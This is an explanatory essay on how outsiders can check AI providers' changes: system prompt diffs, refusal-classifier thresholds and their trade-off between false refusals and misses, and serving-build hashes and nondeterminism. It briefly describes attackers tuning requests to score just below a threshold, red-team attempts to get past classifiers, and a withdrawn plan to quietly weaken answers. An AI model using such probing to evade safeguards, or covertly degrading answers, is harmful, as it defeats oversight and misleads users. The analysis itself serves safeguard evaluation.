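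In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compares the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. His software checks Anthropic's pages once a day and copies the prompts into a repository that displays each change as a diff. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then summarises the changes. It receives both full prompts and the diff so it can check whether a passage that looks new was already there. Willison chose this model partly because it was cheap, but mainly because he worried that Claude's system prompt might influence Claude's opinion of the changes.

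The new prompt forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics or drawing well-known characters. In one of its examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude recognises Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison sent Claude the parent's request, and Claude offered the axolotl in almost the same words as the example. Claude is so unlikely to suggest a skateboarding axolotl by chance that this single attempt is strong evidence that the published example was live. It provides little evidence about how Claude treats other characters, which a verifier would need to test with requests that don't appear in the prompt.

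Willison also doubted it was a coincidence that the ban on lyrics appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. He may well be right, but that explanation comes from the news, not the diff.

Deletions are harder to explain. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to encourage people to keep talking to it, and Fable 5.1's prompt omits that rule. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, offers a charitable explanation, that the rule had made Claude end conversations abruptly, and a less charitable one, that people had been using Claude less.

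The provider may also have dropped the rule because the new model no longer needed it. The prompt for Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and the prompt for Opus 4.7 did not. Willison presumed that the model had lost the habit. The instruction returned in the prompt for Fable 5.1. A provider may thus add a line to suppress a new model's bad habit, and users might then notice no difference. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic lists one prompt per model, so readers can't use the published history to separate the effects of a new prompt from those of a new model.

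The published text is also incomplete. Fable 5's prompt said that Claude could use a tool to end abusive conversations after one warning. Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't mention the tool, but when Willison asked about it, the model described two situations in which it would end a conversation. The instructions may have moved to the tool's description, which Anthropic does not publish. In April, Willison had asked Claude to copy out its tool descriptions and got a list of 23 tools, although a model's account of its instructions may contain mistakes. Breunig worked from a leaked copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, in which a single sentence about using as many searches as needed had replaced detailed guidance on how many to run.

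The history is also not append-only. In summer 2026, Anthropic's page listed three versions of the prompt for Haiku 4.5, dated 15 October 2025, 19 November 2025 and 18 January 2026. Anthropic later gave each model its own page, and Willison described Haiku's as containing the October and January versions. He may have left out the November version, but readers of an ordinary web page cannot rule out that a version has been removed.

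### How often developers explain prompt changes

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if developers said why they had changed a prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues examined 931 commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short message). Only 204 of the messages, or 21.9 per cent, mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts", so only 62, or about 7 per cent of the total, gave any specific information.

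Paixão and colleagues found more explanations in the four open-source agents in their study. They looked at 496 changes and read the review discussions and linked issues as well as the commit messages. Developers gave some reason for 90 per cent of the changes. For 48 per cent they explained the new instructions themselves, and for another 42 per cent they explained only the accompanying software change, such as a new feature. The two studies counted different things in different kinds of projects, so the higher figures do not show that habits have improved. Developers do seem to explain changes more often when they go through review. They gave no reason for 38 per cent of changes made outside the usual review process, compared with 7 per cent of those that went through it.

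Safety was given as a reason for only 13 of the 496 changes. Of the 24 explained changes to instructions about permissions and hard-to-undo operations, two were attributed to safety and 13 to the model's behaviour. A verifier who searched the stated reasons for the word "safety" would miss most of the edits to what an agent may do without asking, and would have to read the instructions to find them.

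## Reading a moved refusal threshold

Entry B records only that a refusal threshold rose from 0.50 to 0.65, which gives a verifier less to build a test from than an edited prompt does. The system no longer refuses requests that score from 0.50 up to 0.65, and it treats the rest as before. The effect on users depends on how many requests fall in that band and how many of those are harmful. A verifier therefore needs to know how the scores of harmless and harmful requests are distributed between 0 and 1.

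In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, to screen requests to a small language model. They list the scores of some individual prompts. The question "What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so entry B's change would release it. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88 and would stay blocked, while one about sniping a local politician scored 0.47 and would get past the filter at either setting. The new threshold would correct only one of these three mistakes. With another classifier, there might be no requests between the old and new thresholds, or much of the harmful traffic might fall there.

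A score from the classifier can be read as a probability of harm only if the provider has calibrated the classifier, so that its scores match how often such requests are harmful, and only on similar traffic. Otherwise, a threshold of 0.65 does not mean that the provider now blocks only requests that are at least 65 per cent likely to be harmful. About three-quarters of the prompts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test were harmful. If a certain score meant a 65 per cent chance of harm there, the same score would mean a chance well below 1 per cent in traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful.

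### The trade-off between two errors

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake: it can block a harmless request or let a harmful one through. For a threshold *t*, the rates of these mistakes are:

*false-positive rate = share of harmless requests that score t or more*

*miss rate = share of harmful requests that score less than t*

Each threshold gives a false positive rate and a miss rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold produces a falling curve. The better-known ROC curve contains the same information but shows the share of harmful requests caught instead of the share missed. Raising the threshold moves the system along its curve, towards fewer false positives and more misses. To lower both rates at once, the provider needs a better classifier, whose curve lies closer to zero on both axes.

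Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried many thresholds on the same 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Three of them show how unevenly the results can change:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.51 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The first step, of 0.01, released two harmless prompts and no harmful ones. The second was about 25 times as large and released 15 harmless prompts and 16 harmful ones. Nobody could have predicted either result from the size of the step.

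The same kind of move can also matter a great deal for one classifier and very little for another. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared two threshold settings for three classifiers of toxic text, all of which had scored well on ordinary tests. One setting struck the best balance between catches and false positives, and the other was low enough to catch every harmful example in the test set. They then modelled where harmful text tends to fall in each classifier's internal representation, and calculated how much of that region would score above each threshold. For the classifier built on BERT, an older language model, the share rose from 55 per cent at the balanced setting to 100 per cent at the cautious one. For those built on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, it stayed at about 90 and 80 per cent respectively.

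### A worked example

In this invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the old threshold, the classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the harmless ones. At the new threshold, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent. The last column shows the results if the provider had instead installed a better classifier that catches 95 per cent and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent.

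| | Old threshold | New threshold | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 900 | 950 |
| Harmful requests let through | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 19,980 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| All blocks | 20,930 | 5,895 | 5,945 |

Blocks fall by 72 per cent with either the new threshold or the better classifier, so the provider could truthfully announce "72 per cent fewer refusals" in both cases. But the new threshold doubles the number of harmful requests let through, while the better classifier doesn't increase it. The two weekly block totals differ by only 50, and chance alone would typically move a count of that size by 70 or 80. Someone who could see every block, but not which requests were harmful, therefore couldn't tell which change the provider had made.

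The new threshold may be the right choice. It lets through about 300 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Most people would accept that ratio if the classifier screens for insults, but many would reject it if the classifier screens for help with pathogens. The ratio depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same error rates would let through only about 30 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, and the number of blocked requests would fall by 52 per cent.

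The provider can directly count only one of these figures, total blocks. To estimate the others, somebody has to label requests as harmful or harmless, including a sample of those the classifier let through. Harmful requests are so rare that estimating the miss rate reliably requires a large sample.

### Why the same threshold can mean different things

A score depends on the classifier and the question it is given. If the provider retrains the classifier, a threshold of 0.50 may block different requests, and a log that records only thresholds will show no change. But if the retrained classifier tends to give higher scores, the provider might raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 to keep blocking the same requests, and Entry B would then record an adjustment that users never notice. Cognetti and Krishnamachari called their classifier through the alias jev-latest, so anyone who copies their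 threshold of 0.765 next year may be applying it to a different model. The entry should therefore identify the classifier's version and, for a general-purpose model such as Jev, the question that the provider asks it.

Some classifiers give hardly any scores between the extremes. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8 per cent of its scores were at 0 or 1. Moving its threshold from 0.50 to 0.65 could change at most 0.2 per cent of the verdicts, so a log entry recording that move would look like a policy change even though the move had almost no effect. This classifier would also be hard to make less strict in a controlled way. When Na limited false positives to 1 per cent, the classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

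Na's own classifier has more evenly spread scores and checks an answer sentence by sentence as the model writes it. Raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 only slightly reduced the share of harmful answers it cut off before the end, from 95.0 to 94.3 per cent. At 0.50 it also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless answers. Na does not give that figure for 0.56, so a reader cannot tell how much the higher threshold reduced these interruptions.

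Error rates also depend on the test prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari took their harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and XSTest. The AdvBench prompts scored 0.98 on average, and the XSTest prompts, which are harder to recognise as harmful, scored 0.87. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 increased the share of AdvBench prompts answered from 0.4 to about 0.8 per cent, and the share of XSTest prompts answered from 7.5 to 14.5 per cent. A provider that reported only the AdvBench results could call the change negligible.

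Their harmless prompts also came from XSTest and were designed to sound dangerous. The 10.8 per cent refusal rate is therefore far higher than ordinary users would meet. In the worked example, that rate would mean almost 108,000 wrongful blocks a week. The rate can shift even on similar prompts. The researchers used part of the data to choose a threshold that would refuse no more than 10 per cent of harmless prompts, but it refused 14 per cent of those they had set aside.

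How often a flag is correct also depends on the type of content. When Na's classifier flagged something, it was right 81.7 per cent of the time on average in text tests, but only 67.7 per cent in tests with images. A single error rate for a product that accepts both would hide this difference.

The classifier is only one part of the system. At a threshold of 0.50, Jev let 22 of the 720 harmful prompts through, but the language model refused five of them, so users would have received 17 answers. The researchers' keyword search also counted three refusals by the language model among the harmless prompts that Jev had allowed, but one of these was actually a good answer. Not every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. One of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unfiltered model and found that six were safe.

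A second check can make a threshold even less informative. In another version of the system, Jev blocked prompts outright only at 0.90 and reviewed the model's answers to prompts that scored between 0.30 and 0.90. A log that covered only the input threshold would show a large rise, from 0.50 to 0.90. The system as a whole answered 5.6 per cent of harmful prompts, up from 2.4, and refused 4.0 per cent of harmless ones, down from 10.8. The simple filter at 0.765 did slightly better, refusing the same share of harmless prompts and answering fewer harmful ones.

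A system can also release harmful text after its classifier has correctly flagged it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get past an early set of classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). One participant seemed to have succeeded, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text. A fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of words, reach the user after the flag.

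### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in the summer of 2026 and explained most of the changes in public. It launched the model on 9 June with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate would have been much higher for a biology student, because Anthropic also said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus for the time being.

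*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this the safety margin, and had made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It had chosen a point on the trade-off curve with few misses and many false positives. According to the *System Card* (2026) published with the model, Anthropic prioritized robustness and coverage so it could launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later.

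A further safeguard was meant to prevent the use of Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. According to the original system card, Anthropic would make the model's answers less effective in these cases without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, instead of switching to Opus. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers and developers objected at once, and within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus like the others.

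In an explanation that Willison reproduced, Anthropic wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," and that making them robust takes time. It could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic said it now considered this the wrong trade-off. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

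Invisible safeguards would prevent most of the checks outsiders can make on a threshold. Users can count refusals and complain about wrongful ones, but someone who receives a quietly weakened answer may conclude that the model isn't very good at the task. A log entry therefore has to state what happens above the threshold as well as where the threshold is. Anthropic recorded the reversal in a dated changelog at the front of the system card and listed the sections it had edited. But it replaced the original description of the safeguard, which an append-only log would have kept, so readers who want the old wording have to look for quotations, such as the one in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi.

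The next change made the safeguards stricter. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

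When Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards in August, it published a figure for the opposite side of the trade-off. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 per cent fewer biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 would now answer most questions about symptoms or lab results, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

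Anthropic's only statement about harmful requests was that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gave no miss rate for either version and did not say how many harmful requests it tested. The 85 per cent figure is good evidence that false positives fell steeply, because the old classifier blocked almost all biology questions and most of those were surely harmless. The figure provides almost no information about misses. Retraining with more detailed rules is a plausible way to get a better classifier, so the change may resemble the last column of the worked example. But Anthropic also describes moving the boundary to allow more requests, and without miss rates nobody outside the company can tell whether more harmful ones now get through.

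A customer who relied on the help centre would have learned even less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* records the change as "Classifier updated: August 6, 2026". The note lists where the update applied first, so a hospital that used Fable 5 through Amazon or Google could see that it would get the update later. The same page explains that Anthropic charges for requests blocked by the classifiers for biology, copying and frontier AI development, including requests blocked before the model has answered. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It also says these classifiers had the lowest false-positive rates as of September, but it doesn't give the rates, so customers can't check how often they pay for requests blocked by mistake.

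The description of the August result had changed by the time Fable 5.1 came out in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the biology safeguards fired 85 per cent less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas in August the figure had covered all biology-related fallbacks. The two reductions could differ a good deal if many of the original fallbacks involved professional research, which the classifier still blocks.

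The same announcement reports a 60 per cent reduction for cybersecurity, described both as a fall in false positives and as a fall in all interventions per Claude Code session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had earlier said that Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop it from finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find. Blocking such a request therefore counted as correct for Fable 5 but would count as a false positive for Fable 5.1. A verifier comparing error rates before and after a change has to check that the provider used the same definition of harmful both times.

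### The case for keeping thresholds secret

Providers have a reason to say little about thresholds. An attacker who knows that a classifier blocks at 0.65, and who can see its scores or imitate them with a similar model, can reword a request until it scores 0.64. Attackers might also use the logged date of a loosening to decide when to retry blocked requests, and the miss rates for each topic to decide where to concentrate. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their description "to preserve system security".

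The threshold itself is probably the least useful of these to an attacker, who, like an honest reader, can learn little from it without the scores. Attackers can also learn a good deal about the boundary by experiment, because a visible fallback shows them which side each request fell on. A provider can slow this down by closing accounts that keep triggering the classifier, but it can't hide the boundary completely from people who are allowed to use the product.

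Verifiers can do without the threshold if they have the error rates before and after the change. Broad rates seem fairly safe to publish, and Anthropic has published them before. Sharma and colleagues reported that adding their classifiers raised a system's refusal rate from 14 per cent to more than 95 per cent on a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, and by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic. Publishing rates still carries some risk, because an attacker who sees a miss rate of 10 per cent may decide that it is worth trying ten different wordings. But a determined attacker would try them anyway, and the rate doesn't reveal which wording will work.

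Miss rates for particular topics or techniques are more sensitive, so the provider can give those to an auditor under seal. Something similar already happens with government testers. Anthropic says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change, and it has promised to share future safeguards for independent testing. But the public learned the results from Anthropic's own report, which said the researchers found both versions extraordinarily strong. For entry B, a public reader would learn more from a signed statement in which the auditor gives a number, such as "the miss rate rose by no more than one percentage point in any category".

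## Reading a new serving build hash

Entry C records only that the serving build has a new hash. The provider's engineers may have corrected a spelling mistake in a diagnostic message that only they read, which can't affect users. Or they may have rewritten the sampling routine, the code that picks each word of an answer from the model's list of likely candidates, and that could affect every answer. Entry C would look the same in both cases, because any edit gives an unrelated hash. If the build isn't reproducible, the hash can change even when the source code hasn't, for example because the compiler wrote the time of day into the file.

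OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may get slightly different answers over time, and provides a field called system_fingerprint to help them track changes (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). A new fingerprint, like a new hash, doesn't show what has changed.

### Five levels of transparency

A hash becomes better evidence as the provider releases more of the material behind it. The draft standard by Laurie and colleagues sorts these releases into five levels. They wrote it for claims about privacy and security, such as a promise that a server does not keep users' requests. They last revised it in September 2026, and the internet's standards body has not adopted it. The last column below applies their levels to entry C.

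| Level | What the provider supplies | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public binary and log | The build's hash, in a public log open to outside witnesses | The provider committed to this build |
| 2. Publicly executable | Level 1, plus a test environment in which outsiders can run the build | How the build behaves in the tests they run |
| 3. Public source code | Complete source code for the released version | What the edit was, if the provider built the file from this source |
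| 4. Reproducible build | Level 3, plus a repeatable build process and a signed record of it | The build contains the published edit and no other |
| 5. Formal verification | A machine-checked proof about a protocol or the software | The proven property holds, under the proof's assumptions |

Someone who can run both builds can send them the same prompts and compare the outputs, although this may miss a fault that the prompts don't trigger. With the source code, a programmer could see whether the provider had corrected a spelling mistake or rewritten the sampling routine, and a reproducible build would confirm that the hashed file was made from that source. A formal proof could establish that the software always deletes a request after answering it, but not that the answers are as good as before, because nobody has defined that property exactly.

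A higher level is not always more useful for judging behaviour. Level 3 does not require a test environment, and the proof at level 5 may cover only the design of a protocol, not the software that implements it. An outsider who can rebuild the serving software bit for bit still can't test the assistant's answers without the model's weights.

Providers rate themselves, and independent evaluators are supposed to check the ratings. A system's overall level is the level of its weakest claim. In the draft's example, a server reaches level 4 for protecting data in transit but only level 2 for preventing changes to its code, so the system gets a 2 overall. A verifier who reads "level 4" in a log entry should check which claim it refers to.

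### Apple's inspectable builds

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which has a public log of hashes, seems to reach level 2. Apple has promised to publish the software within 90 days of each log entry, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for examining the published software. With these tools and a Mac with enough memory, outsiders can list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download a build, start it in a virtual machine and modify it.

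If entry C came from Apple, a researcher could run the old and new builds side by side. This would be a good way to check whether the new build stores data it should delete, but less useful for comparing the builds' answers, because Apple's tools run demonstration models. Apple also releases source code for only some components, including those that produce and check attestations.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) shows why partial source code can mislead. The builds are not reproducible, and the published files lack function names, which makes them harder to read. The researchers reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and experimented with the tokens that prove a device may use the service. When they overwrote a token's signature with zeros, the service still processed the request. Apple's public source code includes a check of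 that signature, but it did not seem to be active. Anyone who had read only the source would have believed that the live system checked the signature. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token, so the gap did not open the service to everyone.

A run-time setting could explain the inactive check, though the researchers did not establish the cause. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the contents page of a later edition of Apple's security guide. The page lists a chapter on properties that Apple can configure at run time and an appendix on the services that read them.

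### What a build hash may leave out

Run-time settings are the most obvious omission from a build hash. WhatsApp's private AI service loaded some configuration files after the hardware had computed the fingerprint that users' phones check, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Someone who altered those files could have compromised the system without changing the fingerprint. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them serious, and WhatsApp fixed this one. Trail of Bits' full audit report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), also lists the lack of a reproducible software image as an obstacle to outside review.

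Google deliberately leaves the full firmware file out of one of the measurements that its confidential virtual machines report. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains that this keeps verification from failing after firmware changes that are unrelated to security or caused only by new build tools. Customers therefore have to trust Google's judgement about which changes matter.

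Routing rules usually belong to different software from the serving build. Even in Apple's design, the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, sit outside the part of the system that users' devices verify. Apple encrypts requests so that the load balancers can't read them, but a load balancer could still send a request to a server that gives worse answers.

Compiler flags, the options that control how source code becomes machine code, affect the hash if the provider compiles everything in advance. Some AI software instead compiles the model's operations when a server starts, so a new flag or compiler version could change the arithmetic without changing the logged file. Apple avoids this by preventing its servers from compiling or loading new code while they run.

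Hardware and numerical precision can affect a model's output more than a reader might expect. Models usually calculate with 16-bit numbers, often in a format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven but needs more memory and time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). The models always chose the most probable next word, so in theory their outputs should not have varied.

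In BF16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. In FP32, it was zero on the competition and 0.12 points on the larger set. A provider that moved a model to different chips could therefore change individual answers, and sometimes a test score, without producing a new build hash.

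### Three faults in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how such changes reach users. Anthropic serves Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. The error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some people got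 poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Vertex AI on 16 September, with Bedrock still to follow.

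The serving build's hash need not have changed. The mistake was in the choice of server, so every affected user could have received a valid attestation from a server running a genuine, logged build. If the log had covered routing, an entry for 29 August might have recorded a load-balancing change, which even Anthropic considered routine. The per-answer receipts Schmalbach proposes would have been more useful, because customers could have compared the receipts for good and bad answers and found that the answers came from different groups of servers.

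On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai greeting, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

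Anthropic calls this a misconfiguration, which suggests that the hash would have changed only if it covered the settings as well as the compiled software. Either way, a reader could not have predicted the Thai characters from the log entry, though users who saw them could tell that something was wrong without a log.

The remaining fault almost exactly matches the example of the rewritten sampling routine at the start of this section. Claude calculated the probability of each possible next token in BF16, but Google's TPU compiler, XLA, converted some operations to FP32 to save time, which a compiler flag permits by default. Because of this mismatch in precision, two parts of the program could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

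In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. (The account gives the date as 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another; a signed log would settle which is right.) But the workaround had also hidden a bug in a compiler operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation was supposed to be slightly inaccurate about improbable tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

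Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast operation with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

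New sampling code would almost certainly have produced a new build hash, so a log reader could have dated the change. But more transparency might not have revealed the fault. Anyone reading the source would have seen engineers fix a known problem and delete a workaround that the fix had made redundant. A reproducible build would have recreated the fault, because everyone would have used the same compiler. Even running the code might not have exposed the fault without the right hardware, since the short program Anthropic wrote to demonstrate the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors.

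Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial releases to small groups missed all three faults. The evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

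### Comparing builds when identical runs differ

A single build often gives different answers to the same question, even when the provider turns off randomness in word choice. If a verifier gives both builds in entry C the same questions and gets different answers, the verifier therefore can't conclude from that alone that the change of build caused the difference.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of a sum can affect its total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects how its chips divide up long sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on the server's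 load.

Those differences matter when two words are almost equally likely. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, a model in one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. Once two answers differ by a word, everything after it can differ too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a discussion of Thinking Machines' work on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the company got 80 different answers when it ran the same prompt 1,000 times on a large open model. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*.

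A verifier therefore needs to know how often the old build disagrees with itself. In this invented example, the provider asks 2,000 questions, and a grader decides whether each pair of answers differs in substance:

| Comparison | Questions with different answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old build, run twice | 80 | 4.0% |
| Old build against new build | 86 | 4.3% |

The new build accounts for at most six more changed answers than usual, judging by the first row. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 between two such counts, so a gap of six is well within the noise. Without the first row for comparison, 86 changed answers might look alarming.

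That doesn't prove that the builds are equivalent. Allowing for chance, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.9 percentage points fewer disagreements to 1.5 points more. If the provider had decided in advance to accept no more than one extra point, this test would be too small to show that the new build qualifies, and at the same disagreement rates it would need about 6,200 questions. Both comparisons should also use the same hardware and a similar load, or the provider may mistake the effect of those differences for the effect of the new build.

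Small numerical differences could also affect safety checks that read a model's internal activity. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports no known earlier work that had isolated this effect. A provider that uses such a check to block requests should compare the check's scores on both builds, as well as the model's answers.

### Faults that an average hides

A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, would touch about 16 of the 2,000 questions. If the old build answers 80 per cent of them correctly and the fault ruins every answer it touches, about 13 correct answers would become wrong, and the score would fall from 80.0 to 79.4 per cent. But if 80 answers already change between identical runs, chance can easily move the score by nine questions in either direction, so a fall of 13 would not stand out. The fall would be smaller still if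 the model recovered from half of the mistakes.

Counting disagreements helps only a little. The fault would raise the expected number from 80 to about 95, a gap that chance could also explain. A test that sends its questions to a server without going through the router would miss a routing error, even in an hour when the error affected 16 per cent of customers' requests.

Users are more likely to notice. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests at random, someone who sends 50 requests has about a one in three chance of encountering it.

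One remedy is to look for the symptom directly. Hardly any English answers should contain stray Thai characters, so 16 such answers in 2,000 would be unmistakable. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. This approach works for faults whose symptoms someone has anticipated.

For other faults, the provider can remove the noise. Thinking Machines wrote versions of the main calculations that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and 1,000 runs then gave identical answers. In one test, this increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, built on this approach. The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable results slowed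 down everything in its batch and cut the server's output by 56 per cent, which may be why providers mostly keep this mode for debugging and verification. A provider could still use it to compare two builds before a release.

In this mode, the spelling correction looks different from the new sampling routine. After the correction, every answer should match the old build's exactly, so even one mismatch would need explaining, let alone 16. A mismatch doesn't prove harm, because a harmless improvement can also change the rounding. *DiFR* (2025) points out that exact comparison requires the same model, software implementation and device, and *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) describes how two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still disagree. For a rewritten routine, the provider would have to go back to counting disagreements and grading the answers. It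 would also need to run the tests on production hardware and at a range of batch sizes, since the compiler bug in Claude's servers appeared only under particular combinations of the two.

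## Which evaluation results make an entry informative

Entries A, B and C would all tell a reader more if the provider attached a test of the system before and after the change. An invented result for entry B might look like this:

| What the provider reports | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | The live configuration, including system prompt, routing, default reasoning effort and any second check; only the threshold differs |
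| Questions | The same 2,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests at both thresholds |
| Harmful requests let through | Up from 5.0% to 10.0%, a rise of 4.0 to 6.0 points |
| Harmless requests blocked | Down from 2.0% to 0.5%, a fall of 1.3 to 1.7 points |
| Worst topic | Cyberattacks (400 requests): misses up from 5% to 14%, a rise of 6 to 12 points |
| Worst language | Swahili (200 requests): misses up from 9% to 19%, a rise of 6 to 14 points |
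| Smallest rise in misses the test would probably have detected | 0.4 points overall, 2 points in a topic with 400 requests |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100. A reader can see that the provider has accepted more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful blocks, and that a disproportionate share of the misses involve users asking about cyberattacks. The provider might show the topic figures only to an auditor.

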